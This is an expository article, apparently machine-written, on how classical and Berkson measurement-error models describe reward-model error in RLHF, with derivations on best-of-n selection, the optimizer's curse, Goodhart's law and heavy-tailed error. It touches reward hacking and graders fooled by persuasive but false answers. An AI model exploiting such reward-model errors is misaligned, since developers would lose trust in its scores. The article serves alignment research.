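# Classical and Berkson measurement error as models of reward model error

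## The two kinds of measurement error

A reward model is a machine-learning model that scores an AI system's output, usually a language model's answer to a prompt, to estimate how good it is. Developers use reward models because training the system takes far more judgments than people can supply. In the usual procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people mark which of two answers they prefer. Developers train the reward model to predict these preferences, then use its scores in place of human judgments.

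A reward model's score will sometimes be wrong, and how to interpret a high score depends on the kind of error. Statisticians have two standard models of measurement error. In classical error, the error is independent of the true value, and in Berkson error, it is independent of the measured value. High scores overstate the true value on average under classical error but not under Berkson error.

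Let V be an output's true value, meaning how good it is by the standard the designers care about. Let U be its proxy score, which the reward model or another grader gives it. Both vary across the reference distribution, the distribution of outputs that the language model produces before anyone optimizes it against the score.

### What developers do with the scores

The simplest use of a reward model is best-of-n sampling. The language model produces n answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the system keeps the answer with the highest score. This leaves the language model unchanged, whereas reinforcement learning adjusts its parameters to make high-scoring answers more probable.

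Developers usually restrain reinforcement learning with a penalty on the KL divergence, a measure of how far the model's output distribution π has moved from the reference distribution π₀. Training then maximizes

E_π[U] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀), where KL(π ‖ π₀) = E_π[log(π(y)/π₀(y))].

Here y is an output and β sets the price of moving. A model that keeps its old distribution pays nothing, and a model that now mostly gives answers it used to give very rarely pays a lot. Best-of-n has no explicit penalty, but the choice of n limits the movement. If no two answers tie, the divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n, or about 1.8 for n = 16. (The winner's percentile rank q has density nqⁿ⁻¹, and the divergence is the average logarithm of that density.)

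Both methods favour outputs with a high U. An output can have a high U because its V is high or because the score overestimates V, and the score alone does not distinguish the two cases. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2023) studied the consequence in a synthetic setting, because human preference data cost too much for careful measurement. A fixed "gold-standard" reward model replaced the humans and labelled the data used to train a proxy reward model. Optimizing such a proxy too far can lower true performance. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure tends to stop being a good one when people make it a target. The RLHF Book's *Lecture 9* describes reward-model accuracy as a proxy for a proxy, because the reward model learns to approximate data that already capture human preferences incompletely. The KL penalty is the common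 remedy, and *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso) shows that its success depends on how often extreme errors occur.

### Classical error

A kitchen scale with a jittery sensor makes classical errors. Put the same loaf on it ten times and the readings scatter around the loaf's true weight, as widely for a heavy loaf as for a light one. In symbols,

U = V + X, with X independent of V and of mean zero.

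According to *Methods to account for uncertainties in exposure assessment*, a guide for environmental health studies, this kind of error comes from an imprecise measuring device whose repeated readings vary around each individual's unknown true value. Blood pressure is a familiar example. In *Bayesian analysis of measurement error models using INLA*, Muff, Riebler and colleagues (2013) reanalysed data on 641 men from the Framingham heart study, a large American cohort study. They wanted to know each man's long-term blood pressure, but the study had only readings from single clinic visits, which daily variation and the instrument could push up or down.

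Because X is independent of V, Var(U) = Var(V) + Var(X), so the readings are more spread out than the true values. If the true weights of a bakery's loaves have a standard deviation of 30 grams and the scale adds noise with a standard deviation of 40 grams, the readings have a standard deviation of 50 grams. The reliability of the readings is the share of their variance that comes from real differences between loaves. It equals Var(V)/Var(U), which here is 900/2500, or 0.36.

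Statisticians worry about classical error mainly because of its effect on regression. A researcher may want to know how steeply an outcome rises with V but have only U. Some of the variation in U is noise unrelated to the outcome, so the fitted line is too flat, by a factor equal to the reliability. *Berkson Error* (2026), a web page on errors in model predictions, demonstrates this with 1,000 simulated data sets whose true slope was 0.8. The average estimate was 0.538, and none of the 95% confidence intervals contained the true slope. The distortion was milder in the Framingham data, where Muff and colleagues estimated a coefficient of 1.66 for blood pressure when they ignored the error and 1.89 when they modelled it.

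### Berkson error

Now suppose that a school records, in place of each pupil's own height, the average height of the pupil's class. The record is wrong for nearly everyone, yet it contains no noise. The true heights scatter around the recorded number, where the scale's readings scattered around the true weight:

V = U + B, with B independent of U and of mean zero.

In the outline of a course on measurement error, Carroll and Ruppert (2002) write of Berkson error that "the real predictor is what you observe plus error."

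The recorded values are now less spread out than the true ones, because Var(V) = Var(U) + Var(B). If class average heights have a standard deviation of 3 centimetres and heights within each class have a standard deviation of 4, the heights of all pupils have a standard deviation of 5.

Researchers often produce this kind of data. *Issues in Implementing Regression Calibration Analyses* (2022) gives the example of occupational health studies that assign each worker the mean exposure of their occupational group. *Estimation of a Heterogeneous Demand Function with Berkson Errors* (Blundell, Horowitz and Parey, 2018) uses a survey that matched American households' petrol purchases with local average prices, although prices within a county vary by up to 10 percent around the mean. Experiments have the same problem when the actual conditions differ from those the researcher set. In a rainforest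 experiment that Muff and colleagues reanalysed, botanists grew 60 seedlings under three target levels of light, but the actual light differed among the fifteen shadehouses.

Joseph Berkson, a physician and statistician who headed the biometry division of the Mayo Clinic, proposed the model in 1950 in a paper titled "Are there two regressions?". Until then statisticians had generally taken classical error for granted. (Berkson's paradox, which also carries his name, is a different matter: a misleading association that arises from the way cases enter a sample.)

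Berkson error can come from a person making a good guess, which is closer to what a reward model does than mechanical sources such as group averages and dials. Hyslop and Imbens (2001), in *Bias from Classical and Other Forms of Measurement Error*, modelled survey answers as optimal predictions, given what each respondent knows. Their 2000 working paper explains that people who know they are unsure of a value may take a question about it as a request for their best estimate. If people who report five hours of exercise a week actually do four on average, each of them could have given a better answer by saying four. Once a respondent has made every such adjustment, the remaining error can't be predicted from the answer. Blundell and colleagues give an older example from labour economics, a 1972 model by Edmund Phelps in which an employer combines a noisy signal of an applicant's productivity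 with the average productivity of similar applicants. The signal has classical error, but the employer's estimate does not, because the employer has already allowed for the noise. Whether a reward model behaves like the signal or the estimate depends on how its developers trained it.

A best prediction guarantees that the score is calibrated, meaning that E[V | U] = U, so the average true value among outputs with a given score equals that score. Berkson's model also requires the error to be independent of the score, so the true values must scatter around the score in the same way at every level. If the taller classes in the school also varied more in height, the class average would still be calibrated, but the error would not be independent of it. Blundell and colleagues found such differences in scatter in petrol prices, whose variability within counties differed substantially across regions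 of the United States, and built them into their estimator. Calibration is enough for claims about the average true value of high-scoring outputs, but claims about rare and extreme outputs also depend on the scatter.

Berkson error is often considered harmless because it leaves the slope of a linear regression unbiased, but Blundell and colleagues warn that this result fails in nonlinear models. In their petrol data, the estimated welfare losses from price changes differed substantially once they allowed for the error. Similar caution applies to reward model scores. Even if outputs with a score of 7 have an average true value of 7, a developer can't tell from that average how many of them are dangerous, and a developer whose losses come mostly from dangerous outputs needs to know that too.

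### Why an error cannot be both

The two equations look so alike that it is tempting to treat them as one claim about "random error". They exclude each other. Let D = U − V be the amount by which the score exceeds the true value. Classical error makes D uncorrelated with V, and Berkson error makes D uncorrelated with U. If both held, then

Var(D) = Cov(D, U − V)
= Cov(D, U) − Cov(D, V) = 0 − 0 = 0,

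so D would be constant, and since its mean is zero, there would be no error at all.

The proof assumes finite variances, but a similar standard result holds when only the means are finite. If E[U | V] = V and E[V | U] = U, then U = V with probability one.

The same identity gives the covariance that each model implies. Under classical error, Cov(D, U) = Var(D), so the score's error rises with the score. Under Berkson error, Cov(D, V) = −Var(D), so the error falls as true value rises, and the best outputs tend to get scores that are too low. This is why Hyslop and Imbens say that the error of an optimal prediction is "by necessity" correlated with the truth. *Regressions with Berkson errors in covariates* (Schennach, 2013) works out the case where all the variables are normally distributed. If scores and true values are measured from the overall mean, items with true value v have an average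 score of v · Var(U)/(Var(U) + Var(B)). In the school example, that factor is 9/25, so pupils who stand 10 centimetres above the overall average belong to classes that are, on average, only 3.6 centimetres above it.

A real score can still contain some error of each kind. Suppose that the score and the true value share a component L, that the score adds noise to it, and that the true value includes something the score cannot see:

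U = L + X and V = L + B, with L, X and B independent and X and B of mean zero.

This is mixed error, and Schennach lists several studies that combine the two kinds in a similar way. The total error D is X − B, which correlates with both U and V. The score is more spread out than the truth if Var(X) exceeds Var(B), and less spread out if Var(X) is smaller. The model reduces to the scale example when B is zero and to the school example when X is zero.

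All of these comparisons assume that the score and the true value are in the same unit. The scale's reading and the bread's weight are both in grams, but a reward model's raw output may not share a unit with the true value. Doubling every score leaves the ranking of outputs unchanged, so best-of-n still picks the same output, but a score that was calibrated before the doubling is no longer calibrated after it.

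### Two senses of "unbiased"

People often defend a measurement by calling it unbiased, and the word has two meanings that match the two kinds of error. The researcher Eric Neyman has drawn the distinction for studies that measure the quality of health programmes. In what he calls the frequentist sense, a study is unbiased if

E[measurement | quality] = quality,

so that repeating the study of one programme many times would give the right answer on average. In a more Bayesian sense, it is unbiased if

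E[quality | measurement] = measurement,

so that the best guess about a programme, once the result is in, is the result itself. *Challenges and pitfalls in analyzing, reporting, and interpreting health effects*, an epidemiological paper, states the same pair in words, with the expected measurement equal to the truth under classical error and the expected truth equal to the measurement under Berkson error.

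Neyman plots two thousand points. Each x is drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, and each y is its x plus independent noise, also with standard deviation 1. If x is a programme's quality and y is the result of a randomized trial, the plot shows classical error. The trial is unbiased in the frequentist sense, but a policymaker who takes a striking result at face value will usually be disappointed.

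The same points can also represent data in which x is the measurement and y is the quality. A real study could produce such data if it measured a programme's short-term effects perfectly and its long-term effects not at all, and if the long-term effects averaged zero and were unrelated to the short-term ones. Quality is then the measurement plus an unknown quantity, which is Berkson error. The study misses half of the variance in quality, but its result needs no discount. It is biased in the frequentist sense, since programmes with a true quality of 2 would get an average measurement of 1. Repeating the study would not reduce the error, because the short-term effects would come out the same every time.

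The example depends heavily on the assumption that the unmeasured part is unrelated to the measured part. If programmes with large short-term benefits tended to do harm later, the measurement would overstate quality where the measured benefits were highest, and the error would no longer be Berkson error. The corresponding worry for a reward model is a grader that responds to an answer's persuasiveness but not its truth. This omission only loses information if persuasiveness is unrelated to truth, but if the most persuasive answers are more often false, high scores will overstate quality.

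### The names in the alignment literature

Research on optimizing flawed scores has often assumed classical error without using the term. The 2022 preprint of Gao and colleagues' *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* illustrates one form of Goodhart's law with a proxy that equals the gold reward plus independent noise. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, an online essay, likewise models optimization as selection for high values of the sum of a goal and an independent error. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) instead formalizes Goodhart's law without assuming independence.

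Searches in 2026 found no work that applies Berkson error to reward models or to Goodhart's law. The nearest match was *Berkson Error*, which uses the term for a statistical model's predictions, where the truth equals the prediction plus a residual that is independent of it. A reward model's score is also a prediction, so applying the term to reward models is a small step. It is still a new application of measurement-error theory, and no experiment has established Berkson error in reward models under that name.

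## What a high score implies under each model

How much a developer should discount a high score depends on E[V | U = u], the average true value of outputs with a score of u. This average is the same for outputs selected for their scores, because selecting by score doesn't change how V is distributed at each score.

### The average true value at a given score

Suppose one of Neyman's health trials gives a result of 4. Quality and noise are both normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, so on average each contributes half of the result, and the policymaker should expect a quality of 2.

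When quality and noise have different variances, symmetry no longer gives the answer, but a short calculation does. Let λ be the reliability, Var(V)/Var(U). Classical error makes Cov(V, U) equal to Var(V), so

Cov(V − λU, U) = Var(V) − λ · Var(U) = 0.

Jointly normal variables with zero covariance are independent. V − λU therefore averages zero at every score, and

E[V | U = u] = λu.

If the noise in the trials had a standard deviation of 3, the reliability would be 1/10, and a result of 10 would imply an expected quality of only 1. A programme that scored 6 in these noisier trials would have an expected quality of 0.6, lower than the expected quality of 1 for a programme that scored 2 in the original trials. Ranking by raw score can therefore favour the option with lower expected quality when some scores are noisier than others, as they would be if a reward model judged long answers less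 reliably than short ones.

If the average true value is μ rather than zero, the formula becomes μ + λ(u − μ), so the discount pulls the estimate towards the average output. This matters when most candidates are bad. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) studied language models that rewrite their own instructions and keep a rewrite if it scores better on a small set of test questions. After the first round, only 4 to 39 percent of the rewrites were real improvements. Under independent normal noise, the paper's rule is to accept a rewrite only if its measured gain exceeds −μ · Var(X)/Var(V). If the average rewrite lowers accuracy by 5 points, true effects have a standard deviation of 5 points, and the noise has a standard deviation of 10, a rewrite needs a measured gain of more than 20 points before the developer should expect any improvement.

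The discount applies even without selection. A policymaker who opens one trial report at random and finds a result of 4 should still expect a quality of 2. If the result is −4, the expected quality is −2. Low scores therefore understate quality as much as high scores overstate it, and the errors cancel across all programmes. They no longer cancel when only high-scoring programmes are selected, because those scores overstate quality on average.

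The formula λu relies on both the true values and the noise being normally distributed. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* proves that it also holds approximately when the true values are normal and the noise has any distribution confined to a narrow range. For other distributions, E[V | U = u] need not be linear in u, and if the noise is heavy-tailed, a very high score can be almost no evidence of a high true value.

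The derivation for Berkson error takes one line. Since V = U + B, with B independent of U and of mean zero,

E[V | U = u] = u + E[B | U = u] = u.

This holds for every distribution with finite means, and the developer doesn't need to know the reliability or the average of the reference distribution. Calibration alone gives the same result.

With mixed error, where U = L + X and V = L + B, a high score should be discounted only for the noise X. B averages zero at every score, so the best estimate of V equals the best estimate of L. If L and X are normal with mean zero, this estimate at a score of u is u · Var(L)/(Var(L) + Var(X)).

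All of these results are cases of one formula. If the score U and true value V are jointly normal with mean zero, then E[V | U = u] = u · Cov(V, U)/Var(U), so true value rises with the score whenever the covariance is positive. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* shows that this is guaranteed when the error has a smaller variance than the true value, even if the error depends on the true value. Berkson error always meets this condition, because Var(V) = Var(U) + Var(B). Classical error can fail this condition and still give a positive slope, as in the trials with a noise variance of 9.

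### Selection that looks only at the score

Consider any rule that decides which outputs to keep by their scores alone. Such a rule makes outputs with a score of u more or less common by some factor w(u). For the usual rules, the factor is:

- **Threshold.** Keeping only outputs with a score of at least c gives w(u) = 1/P(U ≥ c) above the threshold and zero below it.
- **Best-of-n.** The factor is w(u) = nF(u)ⁿ⁻¹, where F(u) is the share of reference outputs that score below u.
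- **Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty.** At the exact optimum of the penalized objective, w(u) = exp(u/β)/E[exp(U/β)].

The last factor comes from rewriting the objective. E_π[U] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀) equals a constant minus β times the KL divergence between π and the distribution proportional to π₀(y) · exp(U(y)/β). It is largest when π equals that distribution. (The average of exp(U/β) must be finite, which rules out scores with a heavy upper tail.)

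If p(u, v) is the joint density of score and true value in the reference distribution, then selection changes it to w(u) · p(u, v). The distribution of V at a given score is the joint density divided by the density of that score. Selection multiplies both densities by w(u), so the factor cancels. For example, true values have the same distribution among selected outputs with a score of 7 as among unselected outputs with a score of 7.

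The average true value after selection is the average of E[V | U] over the scores the rule selects. If the score is calibrated, this equals the average selected score, so the disappointment is zero. With classical error and normal variables of mean zero, the disappointment is (1 − λ) times the average selected score.

By the same argument, the number of candidates doesn't affect an output's expected true value once its score is known. An output that scored 4 as the best of 100 has the same expected true value as one that scored 4 on a single draw. Under classical error, having more candidates widens the expected gap between score and true value only because it produces higher scores, and the gap grows with the score.

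Classical error causes disappointment under best-of-n even without normal distributions. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, gave this effect its name, and *AISC team report* (2023), an essay on Goodhart's law and Bayesian methods, states the inequality for any unbiased proxy. The proof is short. Let i be the output with the highest score and j the output with the highest true value. Then

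E[U_i] ≥ E[U_j] = E[V_j] ≥ E[V_i].

The inequalities follow from how i and j are defined. The equality holds because j depends only on the true values, and classical error has mean zero whatever the true values are. The equality fails under Berkson error because the output with the highest true value tends to get too low a score, so E[U_j] is less than E[V_j].

The optimizer's curse appears even when all the options are equally good. With three such options and noise with a standard deviation of 1 in each estimate, the chosen option's true value falls short of its estimate by 0.85 on average. *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* reports that this disappointment is about 2 for 30 options. The disappointment shrinks as the options' true values move further apart, but more slowly than the 2006 paper indicated, as Smith and Winkler (2007) reported when they corrected an error in their simulation.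 When the true values of the three options are one standard deviation apart, a decision maker picks the best option 73 percent of the time, and the average disappointment is 0.54 rather than the 0.22 originally reported.

Best-of-n compares answers to the same prompt, so the score must be calibrated within each prompt. Suppose that true value V depends only on the prompt, so that all answers to the same prompt are equally good. Let X be independent noise that varies between answers, and let V and X both be normally distributed with mean zero and variance 1. The score U = (V + X)/2 is calibrated over the whole collection of prompts, since the best estimate of V given V + X is half the sum. But the scores of answers to the same prompt differ only by noise. Averaged over prompts, the best-scoring of 100 answers has a score of 1.25 and a true value of zero. A developer who checks calibration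 on answers pooled from many prompts could therefore find it perfect and still gain nothing from selection.

The rule must also use no information about the outputs other than their scores. If developers also filter by length, they need to know the average true value at each combination of score and length. Reinforcement learning can also violate this condition by finding outputs that the reference model almost never produced and whose true values relate differently to the score.

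Even when selection satisfies these conditions, it lowers the correlation between score and true value. Best-of-100 winners have similar scores, but their true values scatter around those scores as widely as before. If both variables are normal and their correlation is 0.71 among a prompt's reference outputs, it is about 0.39 among winners from repeated draws. A developer who compares scores with careful human ratings on winning outputs alone might conclude that the reward model has stopped working, even though the distribution of V given U hasn't changed.

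### The best of 100 outputs

Suppose all variables are normal with mean zero, V has variance 1, and its correlation with the score is √½, or about 0.707. The system keeps the highest-scoring of 100 outputs. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026), a paper on reward hacking in best-of-n, gives the standard result that the largest of n normal draws averages M_n standard deviations above the mean, where M_n is at most √(2 ln n). This bound is well above M_n for small n. For example, M₁₀₀ is about 2.51 and the bound is 3.03.

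Under classical error, a correlation of 0.707 means the noise has variance 1 and the score has variance 2. The winning score averages 1.414 × 2.51, or 3.55. The reliability is one half, so the winner's true value averages half of that, or 1.77.

Under Berkson error, the same correlation means the score and B each have variance 1/2. The winning score averages 0.707 × 2.51, or 1.77, and the winner's true value also averages 1.77.

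The same calculation for other values of n gives:

| Outputs drawn (n) | M_n | Winning score, classical | Winning score, Berkson | True value of the winner, either model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.03 | 1.46 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 2.50 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 1.77 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 2.29 |

The true values agree because, with normal variables, the two models describe the same joint distribution on two scales. If a score U has classical error and reliability λ, then V − λU is independent of U, as calculated earlier, so the rescaled score λU has Berkson error. Best-of-n picks the same output on either scale. Under either model, the winner's true value averages ρ · M_n standard deviations above the mean, where ρ is the correlation between U and V.

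Developers often report a reward model's accuracy, which is how often it prefers the better of two outputs, but this can't distinguish the two error models either. With normal variables, accuracy is 1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π, which is 75 percent when ρ is 0.707. At that accuracy, winning scores could on average be twice the true value, under classical error, or equal to it, under Berkson error. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) assumes normal classical noise when it derives a link between accuracy and the results of optimization. It describes an optimized model by the ratio of its expected true reward to its expected proxy reward, and estimates this ratio directly for best-of-n. In the example, the ratio is 1/2 under classical error and 1 under Berkson error.

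The scale matters when a developer compares the score with something else. Suppose the alternative to the winning output is a human-written answer with a known value of 2. A classical score of 3.55 makes the model's answer look much better, but its expected value is only 1.77, so the developer should use the human's. A Berkson score of 1.77 already equals the expected value, so comparing it with 2 gives the right decision. Classical error also doubles the apparent benefit of another hundred samples, which matters when the developer decides whether they are worth drawing.

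It also arises in reinforcement learning, which trades the score against the KL penalty. If scores are normally distributed, their mean rises by Var(U)/β at the optimum, and the KL divergence is Var(U)/(2β²). Let β be 1, and suppose that each unit of divergence really does offset one unit of true value. With the Berkson score, training raises true value by 0.5 at a divergence of 0.25, for a net gain of 0.25, which is the most that any rule using this score can achieve. With the classical score, training raises true value by 1 at a divergence of 1, for a net gain of zero. The noise makes the classical score rise twice as much as true value, so training continues until the penalty cancels the whole gain. A developer who tunes β by checking the results against true value would choose 2 for the classical score and get the same model as under Berkson error.

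### The scatter that remains

Under Berkson error, the true values of outputs that score u have variance Var(B), which doesn't shrink as u rises. If B is symmetric, half of the selected outputs have true values below their scores, however strict the selection.

In the best-of-100 example, B has a standard deviation of 0.71. About 95 percent of outputs with a score of 1.77 have true values between 0.4 and 3.2. About one winner in a hundred is worse than the average output produced without selection (the exact probability for this correlation is 1/(n + 1), or 1/101 here). The figures are the same for a classical score once the developer has discounted it.

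With normal variables, stricter selection makes outputs below any fixed standard rarer, because it raises the average while the scatter stays the same. Stricter selection may not help much if the blind spot contains rare disasters. Suppose B is 0.5 for 999 outputs in a thousand and −499.5 for the remaining one, independently of the score. B has mean zero, so the score has Berkson error and selection causes no disappointment on average. Yet one selected output in a thousand is a disaster, whether the system chose it from 10 candidates or 10 million. A reward model that can't detect a well-hidden security flaw in a program would behave like this if flawed and sound programs received the same distribution of scores.

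An example from Gao and colleagues' paper shows how much individual results can vary. They used a small reward model to choose among answers to the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The winner among 10 answers was "A sponge", with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. The winner among 100 was about a tornado, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. The winner among 30,000 was about a pothole, with a gold score of 0.55. Their gold scores followed a smooth curve when averaged over many questions, but a developer who will use a single answer should care about more than the average. The example doesn't show which kind of error the reward model had.

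### Regressional Goodhart

The alignment literature discusses these effects mostly as regressional Goodhart. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) lists this as one of four ways in which optimizing a proxy can fail, and defines it as the case where selecting for a proxy also selects for the difference between the proxy and the goal. Manheim and Garrabrant model the metric M as the goal G plus normal noise, which is classical error, and conclude that when M is large, G will be predictably smaller than M. They call this the most fundamental Goodhart effect and write that "it cannot be avoided", whatever measure one chooses.

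That claim treats disappointment and the loss from choosing with imperfect information as the same thing. In the best-of-100 example with classical error, the disappointment is 1.77, the amount by which the winner's score exceeds its true value. A developer who could select by true value would get an average of 2.51 instead of 1.77, so the imperfect correlation lowers the average by 0.73.

Under Berkson error, disappointment is avoidable because the difference between proxy and goal is uncorrelated with the proxy. Selecting for the proxy therefore doesn't select for the difference, and the definition of regressional Goodhart no longer applies. Manheim and Garrabrant's own paper includes such a model in a later passage on causes that a regulator has overlooked, where the goal equals the metric plus another factor and noise. They say that the overlooked factor makes regressional Goodhart worse.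 The factor does increase the loss by weakening the correlation between metric and goal, but if it is independent of the metric and averages zero, a high metric doesn't overstate the goal.

*Goodhart Taxonomy*, Garrabrant's earlier essay on the same four variants, says that the regressional kind appears whenever the proxy and the goal are not exactly the same. That is true of the loss, at least where the difference can change which output wins. No rule that uses only the score has a higher expected true value than picking the output with the highest E[V | U]. With normal variables and a positive correlation, best-of-n already does that, so no arithmetic on the score can improve the choice. The essay still advises choosing the option with the highest proxy value, and looking for proxies that correlate more closely with the goal.

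*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* objects that the regressional case is arguably not Goodhart's law, because the statistical relation between proxy and goal continues to hold. The cancellation of w(u) supports this objection when selection depends only on the score, since the distribution of true value at each score is then unchanged. A developer who knew that distribution beforehand would not be surprised by the results.

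Usually the developer has to estimate it. Smith and Winkler recommend Bayesian methods, which combine each estimate with a prior distribution for the true values and rank the options by the resulting averages. For a single score with normal classical error, this means multiplying the score by the reliability. *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?* points out that a Bayesian correction removes predictable disappointment only if the prior is right. If Neyman's programmes had a quality variance of 1/4 and the policymaker assumed 1, the policymaker would correct a result of 4 to 2, when the right answer is 0.8. The essay proposes calibration against past results as a better goal, but adds that calibration gives little assurance about extreme values that people have rarely encountered, which are the kind that hard optimization produces.

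Hu and Tang's experiments show how well a correction can work with real language models. They scored each instruction on a small random set of questions, so the error was close to classical. They then took the highest-scoring rewrite in each group of four and compared its score with its accuracy on separate questions. With 16 questions in the selection set, the winner's real lead over the group average was 1 to 51 percent of its measured lead, depending on the model and task. In one test, they shrank the measured leads using a reliability estimated from the loop's own records. This reduced the gap between the average measured lead and the average real lead from 5.0 percentage points to 0.6.

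The correction was less reliable for the total gain a loop reported after many rounds. Across 151 runs it removed most of the average overstatement, but the average error within a single setting ranged from −8.5 to +5.8 points. All the candidates in a round share the error in the score of the instruction they would replace, so comparing them with one another can't reveal it. The loops also reused the same questions in every round, which the simple model of selection doesn't cover.

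Better measurement can reduce the loss itself. When Hu and Tang increased the selection set from 16 to 256 questions, their smaller model's real gain on a question-classification task rose from 13.7 to 24.2 points. The larger set made no clear difference on school mathematics problems, but no method gained more than 3.1 points there, so little gain was available from selection. In the best-of-100 example, averaging four scores with independent noise would cut the noise variance to 1/4 and raise the winner's true value from 1.77 to 2.24. As with Neyman's short-term studies, averaging would not reduce Berkson error.

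Under normal error of either kind, more selection always raises average true value, even if classical error makes scores rise faster than true value. Gao and colleagues used this fact to interpret their experiments, in which both best-of-n and reinforcement learning raised the proxy score roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence, as the normal model predicts. They took the difference between the proxy score's slope and the gold score's initial slope as the amount of regressional Goodhart. But the gold score later fell while the proxy score kept rising, which can't happen under the normal model. They concluded that either the noise distribution violated their assumptions or there was another kind of Goodhart effect.

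## How heavy-tailed error separates the two models

When true value and error are both normal, multiplying a classical score by its reliability turns it into a Berkson score. If the error is heavy-tailed, no such factor exists. A developer who selects only the highest classical scores can then lose all the true value that milder selection gained, whereas under Berkson error the average true value rises as much as the score does.

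A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding x falls more slowly than any exponential. In symbols, e^(sx) · P(X > x) grows without limit for every s > 0. Power laws and the log-normal distribution are heavy-tailed, while normal and exponential distributions are light-tailed.

### One large error or two moderate contributions

Under the classical model, an output with a score of 10 could have a true value of 5 and an error of 5, or a true value of 0 and an error of 10. If both quantities are standard normal, the densities of these combinations are proportional to e⁻²⁵ and e⁻⁵⁰, so the even split is about 70 billion times as likely. If both instead have a heavy-tailed density proportional to exp(−√|x|), the densities are proportional to e^(−4.47) for the even split and e^(−3.16) for the single large error, which is now 3.7 times as likely. The results differ because each further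 unit of either quantity reduces a normal density by a larger factor than the last, which makes two moderate contributions more likely than one extreme one. With the heavy-tailed density that factor shrinks, so one extreme contribution is more likely.

When V and X have equally heavy tails, the extreme contribution is as likely to be true value as error. When the error has the heavier tail, it is nearly always error, and the true value can be ordinary. Theorem 5 in the paper by Kwa and colleagues makes this precise for classical error. It assumes that V has a finite mean and that X is subexponential, a slightly stronger property than being heavy-tailed: the sum of two independent copies exceeds a very high level about twice as often as one copy does. It also assumes that t^p · P(V > t)/P(X > t) goes to zero for some p > 1, so that V's tail is sufficiently lighter than X's. Then, as the threshold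 t rises,

E[V | U ≥ t] → E[V].

The selected outputs end up no better on average than unselected ones, although their scores rise without limit. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart.

An output with true value v passes a threshold t if its error is at least t − v. Suppose that the error X satisfies P(X > x) = 1/x³ for large x and the threshold is 100. An output with a true value of 2 passes only (100/98)³, or 1.06, times as often as one with a true value of 0, so selection barely changes the mix of true values. With standard normal error and a threshold of 5, the better output passes about 4,700 times as often.

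The full proof also has to rule out a contribution from extreme true values. It divides the possible values of V into four ranges, using a margin that grows slowly with t:

- **Far below zero.** These values are rare to begin with, and they need an even larger error to pass.
- **Near the middle.** X's tail is so flat here that V keeps almost its original distribution.
- **Between the margin and just below t.** V and X would both have to be fairly large, which is less likely than one very large X.
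- **Near t or above.** V could pass almost unaided, but its lighter tail makes this much rarer than a large error. The extra factor t^p matters here, because true values of size t could raise the average even if they were rare.

When the error is independent of the true value, selection can't push the average true value below E[V], because a higher true value never reduces an output's chance of passing. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) considers a goal that is uniform between 0 and 1 and an independent error that follows a power law. As the threshold rises, the average goal first improves, then drops sharply and returns to its unselected level. The paper's rough rule for such errors is that the share of candidates selected should be at least the ratio of the error's standard deviation to the goal's. By that rule, even if the score has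 a correlation of 0.99 with the goal, selection should keep at least the top 14 percent. The rule leaves out a constant that depends on the tail, so this figure is only an order of magnitude, but it shows that a high overall correlation doesn't make the highest scores reliable.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang also tried log-normal error. Their numerical results suggested that the average goal rises, falls and then rises again, though they warned that the computations might be unreliable. Theorem 5 covers this case, so any second rise must eventually reverse.

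Light-tailed error can have the opposite effect. Theorem 6 assumes that P(X > t + 1)/P(X > t) goes to zero as t grows, which holds for normal error. If V also has a finite mean and no upper bound, then E[V | U ≥ t] grows without limit. Each extra unit of error becomes rarer relative to the last, so one more unit of true value increases an output's relative chance of reaching the threshold by a larger and larger factor.

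Exponential error falls between the cases covered by the two theorems. If the error X satisfies P(X > x) = e⁻ˣ and the true value V is standard normal, then an extra unit of true value multiplies the chance of passing any high threshold by e, and E[V | U ≥ t] approaches 1 as t grows. Raising an already high threshold would therefore increase the scores but leave the average true value of the selected outputs almost unchanged.

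These results carry over to best-of-n, because any rule that favours higher scores is a mixture of threshold rules. As n grows, the mixture puts nearly all its weight on high thresholds. The average true value of the highest-scoring sample therefore has the same limit as E[V | U ≥ t] as t grows.

### Why large Berkson errors do no such harm

Selecting by a Berkson score doesn't favour large errors, so the selected outputs' average true value equals their average score. For any threshold t,

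E[V | U ≥ t] = E[U | U ≥ t] ≥ t.

B can have infinite variance and a tail as heavy as a finite mean allows. The average true value of the selected outputs is still at least t, so catastrophic Goodhart cannot occur as t rises without limit.

Under Berkson error, outputs that score above a threshold also have an average true value above it, but there may be no outputs that score that high. If a Berkson score never exceeds 1, selecting by it can never raise average true value above 1, even if some outputs have a true value of 5. In the extreme case, a score that gives every output the population average is perfectly calibrated but useless for selection. A classical score with normal error could do better than either, since by Theorem 6 its gains are unlimited when V is unbounded.

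A heavy-tailed B also makes the average harder to estimate, because a few outputs with very large positive or negative values can dominate it. A developer who checks 50 selected outputs may see none of these extreme values.

### Ten large errors among 10,000 outputs

A finite example shows the difference. Suppose that a language model produces 10,000 outputs whose true values are standard normal. The score is exact for all but ten, and those ten, picked without regard to true value, have scores that are 10 points too high. (Subtracting 0.01 from every score would make the errors average zero and leave the ranking unchanged.)

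The highest true value among 10,000 outputs is usually a little below 4, so the ten faulty outputs take the top ten places, although their true values average about 0. The next 90 places go to the best of the other outputs, whose true values average about 2.7. The top 100 average about 2.4, so a developer does well by keeping 100 outputs but gains nothing by keeping only ten.

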